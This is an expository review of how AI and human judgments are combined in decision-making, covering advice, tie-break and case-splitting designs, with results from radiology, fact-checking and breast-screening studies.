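Joint approval requires the person to judge the case independently. An advice design looks similar because a person signs every decision, but when a radiologist signs a recall the AI recommended, her signature shows only that she didn't object. If she signs whatever the AI recommends, the made-up programme gets the AI's 150 misses and 900 false alarms and also pays for 10,000 readings.

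### What advice can add

Suppose the radiologist forms a view and then sees the AI's answer. If they agree, she keeps her verdict. If they disagree, she either switches or stands firm. Berger and colleagues express her final accuracy in terms of four quantities: the probability *h* that she is right unaided, the probability *m* that the AI is right, the share *g* of correct opposing advice that she accepts, and the share *b* of wrong opposing advice that she accepts. If the errors are independent,

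accuracy with advice = *h* × *m* + *h* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*) × *m* × *g*.

The first term covers cases where both were right from the start, the second those where she rightly stands firm, and the third those where she rightly switches. Subtracting *h* gives

gain over working alone = (1 − *h*) × *m* × *g* − *h* × (1 − *m*) × *b*.

If she ignores all advice, *g* and *b* are 0 and she gains nothing. If she accepts all of it, both are 1 and her accuracy equals the AI's. If she accepts the same share of good and bad advice, the gain is that share multiplied by (*m* − *h*), so her accuracy falls between her unaided accuracy and the AI's. To beat both, she has to accept good advice more often than bad.

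Accepting wrong advice is *over-reliance*, and rejecting correct advice is *under-reliance*. A warning that the AI makes mistakes may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. To reduce both, people have to get better at telling correct advice from wrong.

In ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people adopted 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 20% of the wrong advice. In the made-up programme, the AI catches 170 of the 200 cancers that the radiologist misses. If she adopted its advice at the same rates, for women with and without cancer, she would accept it on 58 of those 170, but its wrong advice would also lead her to dismiss 24 cancers she had found herself.

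| | Misses | False alarms | Readings | Harm, if a miss counts nine times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 200 | 900 | 10,000 | 2,700 |
| AI alone | 150 | 900 | 0 | 2,250 |
| Advice | 166 | 787 | 10,000 | 2,281 |
| Tie-break | 88 | 252 | 11,910 | 1,044 |

The advice makes the radiologist better, but the AI alone would do slightly less harm than she does with its advice. At the prices in the previous section, the AI alone would also be cheaper, whatever a miss costs. Advice could help her much more than this. If she accepted all the good advice and none of the bad, she would make only the errors she shares with the AI, 30 misses and 90 false alarms.

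### Counting the same evidence twice

To judge an AI's advice well, a person has to know how much of the AI's evidence she already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of the cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags her, she has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag her and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

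But suppose the doctor and the AI both base their judgments on the same blood test, and the AI has no other data. Its flag then adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the flag as independent confirmation counts the same evidence twice, a mistake called *correlation neglect*, and will act as if the chance were 83.1%.

Amin and colleagues model a person who estimates an unknown quantity, such as the severity of an illness, from many small clues. The AI also has clues, some of which she already knows:

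overlap = (AI's clues that the person already has) / (all the AI's clues).

The *precision* of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a better source has a higher precision. Let *p*₀ be the precision of the background knowledge that anyone would start from, *p*ₕ that of the person's own clues and *p*ₐ that of the AI's, and let *T* be the sum of all three. The average squared errors are

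person alone: 1 / (*p*₀ + *p*ₕ)

AI alone: 1 / (*p*₀ + *p*ₐ)

person with advice: 1 / *T* + 2 × overlap × *p*ₐ / *T*².

The last formula describes a person who knows how precise each source is but thinks the sources are independent. Its first term is the error she would have if they were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap.

Suppose all three precisions are 1 and the overlap is complete, so the AI's estimate is the same as hers. She should settle halfway between the background expectation and her own estimate, as she would have done without the advice. Because she thinks two independent sources agree, she instead goes two-thirds of the way from the background expectation to her estimate, and her average squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

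More generally, if less than half of the AI's clues overlap with hers, advice always improves on her unaided judgment. If more than half do, it helps only when

*p*ₐ > (*p*₀ + *p*ₕ) × (2 × overlap − 1).

A strong AI creates the opposite problem, because the person may worsen an answer that was better than her own. The table shows the best choice when the background knowledge and the person's clues each have a precision of 1.

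| Overlap | Withhold the advice if the AI's precision is | Give the advice if it is | Let the AI decide if it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | never | below 2.56 | above 2.56 |
| 67% | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.11 | above 1.11 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

With these numbers, once the overlap exceeds 75%, advice is not the best choice at any level of AI quality. The organisation should use the person alone until the AI is better than she is, and then use the AI alone.

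Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse after seeing the AI's advice, and the AI alone would never outperform her. Because this model assigns no cost to her time, the only reason to withhold advice or automate fully is that people make mistakes in combining evidence. Amin and colleagues also argue that a better AI does not necessarily overlap less with people, because it may draw more clues from the same pool. If people never learn to use advice better, the AI alone eventually outperforms a person who sees its advice.

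The model is useful for seeing what can go wrong but not for choosing a design, because Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real jobs to future work. It also assumes that people know exactly how much to trust the AI, which they often don't.

### Radiologists with an AI adviser

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested AI advice on 227 professional radiologists, using chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Depending on the condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays but had no access to any patient's history. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference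 answers.

The team ran the experiment in three versions:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that their memories would fade.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

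The second and third versions show how the AI changed one radiologist's opinion of one patient.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own closer by about 18% of the usual gap between the two, but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, brought their probabilities 4% closer to the reference answers. The specialists who gave those answers had also seen the history, so the comparison may somewhat favour radiologists who had it.

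The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's advice helped when it gave a very low probability of disease, and hurt when it gave an intermediate one. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but hurt those who had been confident that a patient did not have the condition.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. They worked with *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

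log-odds with advice = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds without advice).

Here *b* and *d* are weights. For someone who reasons perfectly, both are 1, and the evidence from the AI includes only what she didn't already know. The radiologists' weights were about 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for their own opinion, so they gave the AI too little weight. In the model that fitted best, they also neglected the overlap, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

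Giving the AI too little weight wouldn't by itself explain the losses, because a radiologist who weights her own opinion correctly would still move her estimate in the right direction, just not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and her own can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 50%, and the AI puts it at 30%. If she treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, she should raise her estimate, because 30% is well above 10%. But the AI analysed the same X-ray and gave a lower figure than she did, so she may need to lower her estimate. In the experiment, AI probabilities between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when combining the two correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the two sources as independent shifts the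 probability in the wrong direction in 21.5% of judgments.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked whether the AI, a radiologist without the AI, or a radiologist with it should decide each case, given the AI's probability and a cost of $10 per reading. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As misses become more expensive, radiologists should take up to half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's answer. They conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI", which amounts to a split design. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to them with AI advice.

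This calculation treats one condition at a time, while a real chest X-ray may show several. It also assumes that radiologists would read the same way if they knew the AI had handled the clearer cases. The participants had studied 50 examples of the AI's output but had not spent months using it with feedback on their errors. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether such training would help.

### Evidence from many experiments

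Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the analysis mostly covers AI advice to people. They measured differences with *Hedges' g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

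People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). The first figure matters most to an organisation that must leave decisions to people, and the second to one that is free to automate them.

The result depended heavily on who was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (*g* = −0.54). One team found both patterns with the same experimental set-up and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task:

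| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed fit this explanation, since the AI outperformed the clinicians in all four failures. If the explanation is right, advice works best where the AI is weaker than the person, and a programme may lose the benefit as its AI improves.

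The type of task mattered too. The average effect of combining people and AI was negative on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). It was positive on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), though there were too few of these results to rule out chance.

These experiments are now old, and the losses seemed to be fading even then. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. But the losses reappear in newer work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than people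 alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments, but is still a clear loss. The AI agents may also have missed studies or misread them, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, two largely separate bodies of evidence lead to the same conclusion, that advice usually improves people's performance without making the pair better than its stronger member.

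### Advice compared with the tie-break

Berger and colleagues compared giving people AI advice with their tie-break design, the hybrid confirmation tree. Their ten datasets contain more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases, in areas including skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake reviews and rearrest. They used the judgments people had made with advice, and worked out what the tree would have decided from judgments made without advice.

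The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points. The difference comes from how each design settles disagreements:

| When the AI contradicts the first person | AI is right | AI is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advised person adopts the AI's verdict | 34% | 20% |
| Tie-breaker sides with the AI | 71% | 53% |

People who received the AI's advice usually kept their first opinion, whether or not it was correct. This prevented some errors when the AI was wrong, but because the AI was right in 77% of cases, it caused more errors than it prevented.

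On average, the AI contradicted the first person in 34 of every 100 cases, correctly in 21 and wrongly in 13. At the rates in the table, people advised by the AI would settle about 18 of these 34 disputes correctly. The tree would settle about 21 correctly, as would always following the AI. On these averages, much of the tree's advantage comes from siding with the AI more often, and a programme with a strong AI could get a similar result without any human readings.

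The tree's advantage also depends on the AI usually being right. The tree was about 10 percentage points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those gaps stayed the same, the tree would no longer be more accurate overall once the AI was right less than about 53% of the time. An organisation that worries that its AI could suddenly fail, for instance after a change of equipment, may therefore prefer to show the AI's answer as advice to people who are reluctant to change their minds, rather than use people as tie-breakers.

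The tree took more human work than advice, because it needed a second person to break ties in 22% to 49% of cases. On average, it beat advice by 8 points when the first person was a weak performer and by 1.9 points when the first person was a strong one, but it did 1 to 3 points worse than advice when the tie-breaker was weak.

In the deepfake and rearrest datasets, people recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have affected the result by making them more reluctant to change their answer. People who see the AI's answer before forming their own might follow its advice more often, whether the advice is good or bad.

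The main problem for the people who judged hotel reviews was that they trusted the AI too little. They were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so accepting every recommendation would have made them right 87% of the time, compared with about 69% under the tree's formula. On the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so trusting the AI more would not have helped. Advised people could have matched the tree there only by becoming much better at telling good advice from bad.

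### Better advice

One reply to these results is that designers have been training AI advisers for the wrong goal. When an AI is trained to be right as often as possible, much of the training goes toward cases that people already judge well. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested an alternative in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants.

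Each participant decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. The participant knew which job each applicant wanted, while the AI had only their personality type. Every engineering applicant was good, so participants needed no help with those. In sales, 60% of applicants were good, and in communications, 40% were. For these two jobs, personality type helped to identify the good applicants.

The "predictive" AI gave the best recommendation for all applicants of a given personality type. The "complementary" AI gave the best recommendation for the applicants of that type who weren't engineers. For one type, this changed the advice from "hire" to "don't hire". That was bad advice for the engineers of that type, but participants knew who the engineers were and could overrule it. Two other versions gave no recommendation for some types, leaving participants to decide.

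| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Predictive, sometimes silent | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary, sometimes silent | 80.1% |

The best AI working alone would have been right 76% of the time. People given predictive advice only matched that accuracy, while people given complementary advice exceeded it. Working alone, the complementary AI could not have been more accurate than the predictive one, so comparing the two AIs without people would not have shown which gave better advice.

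The game made this unusually easy because its designers knew exactly what participants knew, and participants could look up how job and personality type determined an applicant's quality. A hospital would have to compare records of its doctors' unaided decisions with the true answers to learn where they make mistakes. It would also have to predict how doctors respond to advice, and their responses may change with the advice. When only records of unaided decisions are available, McLaughlin and Spiess propose training the AI on people's mistakes. Amin and colleagues likewise recommend training AI to predict what people miss.

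Another approach is to have the AI explain its answers so that people can spot the bad ones. The evidence for this is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 meta-analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may be responsible.

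Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 kinds of explained advice. The tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three in which it was less accurate involved the hotel reviews, where a tie-breaker was barely better than chance. For dermatologists judging skin lesions, adding explanations to plain advice did not improve accuracy, while the tree raised it by 3 points.

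People may gain more if they can question the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. They estimate that accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model that was right less often than the people were. People improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

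Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to 1,621 people who had received one-way advice with explanations. On every question the AI got wrong, these people did worse than people without advice. The contrast suggests that conversation helps people find errors, although the two datasets involved different tasks and different kinds of AI. Conversation also takes time, which matters more to a programme with 10,000 images than to someone solving a few physics problems.

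### Separating the roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiologist experiment, and the physician Eric Topol reached a more radical conclusion in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. They argue that AI and radiologists should have separate roles, because radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. The Radiological Society of North America describes their three models in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*:

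- *AI first.* The AI does the opening part of the work, such as gathering the relevant history from a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- *Doctor first.* The radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- *Case allocation.* The AI handles some cases, a radiologist handles others, and the two share the rest.

Case allocation is a split design with an added group of cases that the AI and the radiologist share. The other two models divide the work on each case, so the AI and the radiologist do different jobs instead of both giving a verdict. A hospital could also switch between models. In one RSNA example, a trauma centre uses the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when it teaches trainees.

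The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports allocating whole cases, but it did not test the other two models. There is less evidence on dividing a task into parts. The 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments that assigned parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = 0.22) could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results, but this does not show that it caused them. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, workload and patient outcomes.

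One risk of the AI-first model is that the person depends on the AI for the information needed to correct it. In the radiologist experiment, the clinical history was useful partly because the AI did not have access to it. If the AI selects which parts of the history a radiologist reads, both may reach the wrong conclusion because of a detail it leaves out.

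## Fact-checking experiments that compare the designs

The radiologist experiment favoured dividing cases between the AI and people, but that conclusion came from a calculation, because none of the radiologists worked under a split design. Two of the economists behind it later tested several designs on a simpler task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to judge whether statements were true or false, and compared split designs, advice designs and people working alone.

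### When the AI should decide

Suppose a calibrated AI gives a statement the probability *x* of being true. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above 50% and "false" otherwise, so it is right with a probability equal to the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. The alternative is to tell a person what *x* is and let her decide, after whatever research she chooses to do. Agarwal and colleagues define

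*V*(*x*) = probability that a person who is told *x* classifies the statement correctly.

The more accurate choice is to let the AI decide when

the larger of *x* and 1 − *x* > *V*(*x*).

For example, if the AI is 90% sure and people who are told this are right only 85% of the time, the AI should decide. As in the model by Amin and colleagues, such a gap arises only because people make mistakes when they combine evidence.

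*V* also shows whether people should see exact probabilities. Suppose half of the statements in a batch have a probability of 20% and the other half 80%. People who are told only that the average is 50% will be right *V*(50%) of the time. If they see the exact figures, their accuracy will be the average of *V*(20%) and *V*(80%). This average is higher than *V*(50%) if *V* is shaped like a bowl, so the exact figures help. They make no difference where *V* is a straight line.

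All this assumes that *V* stays the same whatever the design. A person who hears "70%" must be equally accurate whether the AI gave every statement 70% or gave half of them 50% and the other half 90%, and the wording must not affect accuracy either. If the assumption holds, a single experiment in which people see exact probabilities is enough to predict their accuracy under many other designs. It can fail if the same statements are easy for both people and the AI, because a mixed batch then contains some easy statements on which people do better than *V* predicts.

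### Measuring *V*

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults recruited online each judged 30 statements. The statements came from *FEVEROUS*, a database that Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) built from Wikipedia. Annotators wrote statements from short passages and tables, and others looked for evidence and labelled the statements. Agarwal and colleagues kept 41,969 statements, of which 65.4% were true.

The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, without access to the web. The team asked it whether each statement was true or false, took the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, and calibrated them against the labels. Participants saw the calibrated probability, could search the web, and gave their own probability, which counted as "true" if it was above 50%. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of winning $20, and they saw the right answer after every statement.

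Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. These similar averages hide a clear pattern:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when the AI's probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. *V* was roughly bowl-shaped, so the best design was for the AI to decide cases outside the range and for people, shown the exact probability, to decide cases inside it.

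### Five designs side by side

In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) announced the designs and their cut-offs before the second stage began. In September 2024, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five designs, in random order. The last column shows the average human work across all statements, including those the AI decided.

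| Design | What people saw | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human work per statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split with advice | The AI's probability, for statements from 33% to 69% | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Split without advice | Only the average (57%), for statements from 40% to 67% | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Advice | The AI's probability, for every statement | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
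| Three-level advice | One of three averages (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People alone | Only the overall share of true statements (65%) | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Advice from the AI made people more accurate, but they remained slightly less accurate than the AI alone. Only the two designs that split the cases between the AI and people were more accurate than the AI alone. For 10,000 statements, the split without advice would take about 45 hours of human work and prevent 140 of the AI's errors, or about 19 minutes per error. Adding advice would take another 11 hours and prevent about 20 more errors, but that improvement could easily be due to chance. An organisation that must leave every decision to a person should still show that person the AI's view, and showing it as one of three levels works as well as giving exact figures.

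The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest miss, for people alone, probably occurred because the key assumption failed. The prediction came from statements to which GPT-4o gave a probability of about 65%. In the second stage, participants saw "65%" for every statement, including those that were easy for the AI, which were also slightly easier for people. The shortfall in the advice design needs another explanation, because people saw exact probabilities in both stages. The second group may have been less accurate because they judged more statements and worked faster.

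The three-level design also exposed a weakness in methods that route cases using records of people's unaided accuracy. Based on those records, people would have been right on 61% of the statements in the lowest level, but participants who knew that only 24% of these statements were likely to be true got 73% right. A programme that routes cases should therefore tell its staff what kind of cases they are getting.

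### Why advice added so little

A probability is most useful when it is close to 0% or 100%, but when cases are divided between AI and people, the AI decides the cases with those probabilities itself. People get the statements that the AI rates between about 40% and 67%, where *V* is nearly a straight line. A person still has to look up the answer whether the AI gives a statement 45% or 60%.

When the AI was confident about a statement, people did worse than the AI's estimate they were shown. They may have trusted the AI too little or their own research too much. To compare these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight participants gave each source, using log-odds as in the radiologist experiment. The correct weight for both is 1. Participants gave about 1.6 to their own evidence and 0.8 to the AI's, while the radiologists had given 0.87 and 0.26.

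Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, and a person's own research suggests 25%. If the two sources are independent, the correct combined probability is 57%, so she should answer "true". With the participants' weights, she arrives at 34% and answers "false". Correcting only the weight she gives her own research would be just enough to change her answer to "true", but correcting only the weight she gives the AI would not.

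The team estimates that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The overconfidence is also visible in the first-stage answers. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false.

Moehring suggested in an interview (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*) that radiologists learn over time how far to trust their own judgment. If so, training should teach amateur fact-checkers to doubt their own research, but teach radiologists to give the AI more weight.

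People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain that it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Spending less time would make sense if they then followed the AI, but they sometimes didn't. However, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that seeing the AI's probability hardly changed the quality of people's own evidence overall. The exception was statements that the AI rated below 25%, where the share that people would have judged correctly from their own evidence fell by 2.7 percentage points.

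If people give the AI too little weight relative to their own research, a designer could exaggerate its confidence to compensate. The team calculated the accuracy people would reach if the display showed 100% whenever the AI's probability was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. Accuracy would be 74.7% if people responded as before, but would fall to 73.3% once they learned what the figures really meant, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest advice.

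The experiment did not test joint approval, but one of its calculations suggests a limit on that design's accuracy. The best formula the team found for combining the AI's probability and an advised person's probability into a single verdict was right 75.3% of the time, barely more than the split with advice. Requiring both to agree is one such formula, so it could hardly have beaten that figure, though an organisation might still want it to prevent one kind of error. The limit doesn't apply when people judge without seeing the AI's answer, or when a second person breaks ties.

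### A stronger AI

Since *V* describes people, it can be combined with a different AI's probabilities. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements. The GPT-4o figures differ slightly from those above because they are predictions for this smaller sample.

| AI | AI alone | Advice on every statement | Best split | Share sent to people |
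| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With web search, the best split still sends about one statement in seven to a person, but this hardly improves accuracy. Most of those statements lie near the edges of the 33–69% range, where people are barely better than the AI. Out of 10,000 statements, people would check 1,390 to prevent 30 to 40 errors, which is worthwhile only if preventing one error justifies roughly 40 checks. Having a person decide every statement with advice from Sol would be 3.4 points less accurate than using Sol alone.

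No one worked with Sol in this analysis, which assumes that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as participants responded to GPT-4o's in 2024. If people's accuracy on the statements they received were just three percentage points lower, the benefit of the split would disappear. There is good reason to expect some decline. In 2024, participants could search the web and the AI could not, and they reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements. If Sol has already searched the web and is still unsure, a person's search may not help much.

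Sol's own score may be too low because the team asked it to state a probability, and it often gave round numbers, which hide differences between statements. When GPT-4o had to answer this way, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5%.

Wrong labels are another problem. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found the label wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share held for all the disagreements, Sol's real errors would make up about 5% of the statements instead of nearly 14%. In an earlier check of 50 random statements, the team disagreed with three labels and found too little information to judge another three.

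Some ambiguity comes from the labelling rules. Aly and colleagues let annotators mark a statement as refuted if, given the evidence, they would feel misled by it. An article that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer therefore counts as refuting the statement that she is Canadian, although it doesn't rule out a second nationality. Annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.65. Such labels are good enough for showing that advised people beat unaided people by more than three points, but too rough for determining whether people still improve on an AI like Sol by a few tenths of a point.

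### Rating an AI's own answers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study from October 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a split design on a more practical task, judging whether sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users, and three trained raters had supplied the reference labels. The design, which the researchers call *confidence-based hybridization*, splits cases between the AI and people using a threshold on the AI's confidence.

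The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to break a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations and give a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted answers. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of answers that gave that verdict became the AI's confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Lay people recruited online, working without its help, were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of several people was right 80.6% or 84.7% of the time (the paper gives both figures). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

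This gain of 1.6 points over the AI alone matches the gain from the best split in the GPT-4o experiment, but it took more human work per case, because each sentence had about 5.5 human ratings. The measured gain is probably also somewhat too high, because the team chose the threshold using the same sentences it used to measure accuracy.

The team then gave separate groups of people different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Help that included the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall benefit. The most useful help was a list of search results and selected quotations, with no verdict:

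| | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All uncertain sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People without help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| People with search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |

This result is compatible with the finding that advice added almost nothing when cases were divided between the AI and people. When the AI is unsure of the answer, a probability near 50% is little help to a person, but a relevant quotation can save them part of the search and may settle the question even if the AI has misread it.

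With several ratings per sentence and this kind of help, the majority was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, and the split reached 91.3% overall. Some of the extra two points probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individuals without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. In that round, the split reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotations, so the help no longer made a clear difference. Showing these practised raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

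Xu and colleagues, whose team included one of the same researchers, found that help was less useful on a broader set of tasks. When they showed people the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, accuracy rose by about ten points on the questions the AI was least sure of, to roughly the AI's own level. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

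They also had the AI break questions into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure of to people. This helped with long texts and factual searches, but not with spotting deceptive AI behaviour. In a conversation about gardening, for instance, the AI produced questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously.

### Experts and contested claims

All of these experiments used lay people. Professional fact-checkers would probably be right more often on the statements an AI is unsure about, so a wider range of statements would be worth sending to them. They might also know better when to trust their own research. But adjusting the cut-offs to individual skill might not help much. When Agarwal and colleagues calculated separate cut-offs for stronger and weaker participants, predicted accuracy rose by at most about half a percentage point.

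The statements in the 2024 experiment were also politically neutral, and each had a definite label. The team had removed those for which Wikipedia offered too little evidence, but a newspaper or online platform can't avoid such claims. On political claims, *V* could vary with the reader's views as well as with the AI's probability. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) added accuracy labels from ChatGPT to news headlines and asked people how accurate the headlines seemed. The labels had a strong effect, but its size depended on whether a headline suited the reader's political side. A platform that set its cut-offs using neutral statements could therefore send the wrong political claims to people.

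## Breast cancer screening: both designs in use

Breast screening has applied the same designs as the Wikipedia fact-checking experiments to hundreds of thousands of women. Unlike the fact-checkers in those experiments, the experts in breast screening already work in pairs.

### Double reading

In most of Europe's organised programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a case usually goes to further discussion if at least one of them finds it suspicious. Programmes call this step consensus or arbitration.

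*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the rule in Britain. Some centres use a tie-break design, in which only disagreements go to arbitration, so two votes for recall are enough. Other centres arbitrate every case that either reader wants to recall, so the two readers can clear a woman by agreeing, but only the arbitrators can recall her. Under both rules the arbitrators know the first readers' opinions, unlike the tie-breakers in the hybrid confirmation tree.

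Arbitration removes a large share of the false alarms. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, studied 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. At least one of two radiologists flagged 4,104 of them. A panel of two radiologists then recalled 1,629, of whom 250 had cancer. First readers can flag cases more readily when a panel checks their work, like the lenient evaluators in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy.

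Researchers have tried AI at several points in this process, with anything from no formal authority to the power to send women home.

### A tag and a warning

In Germany's PRAIM study, the AI only advised radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal", but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and she could change her verdict or keep it. She saw this warning only after reaching her own verdict, but she could see the "normal" tag from the start.

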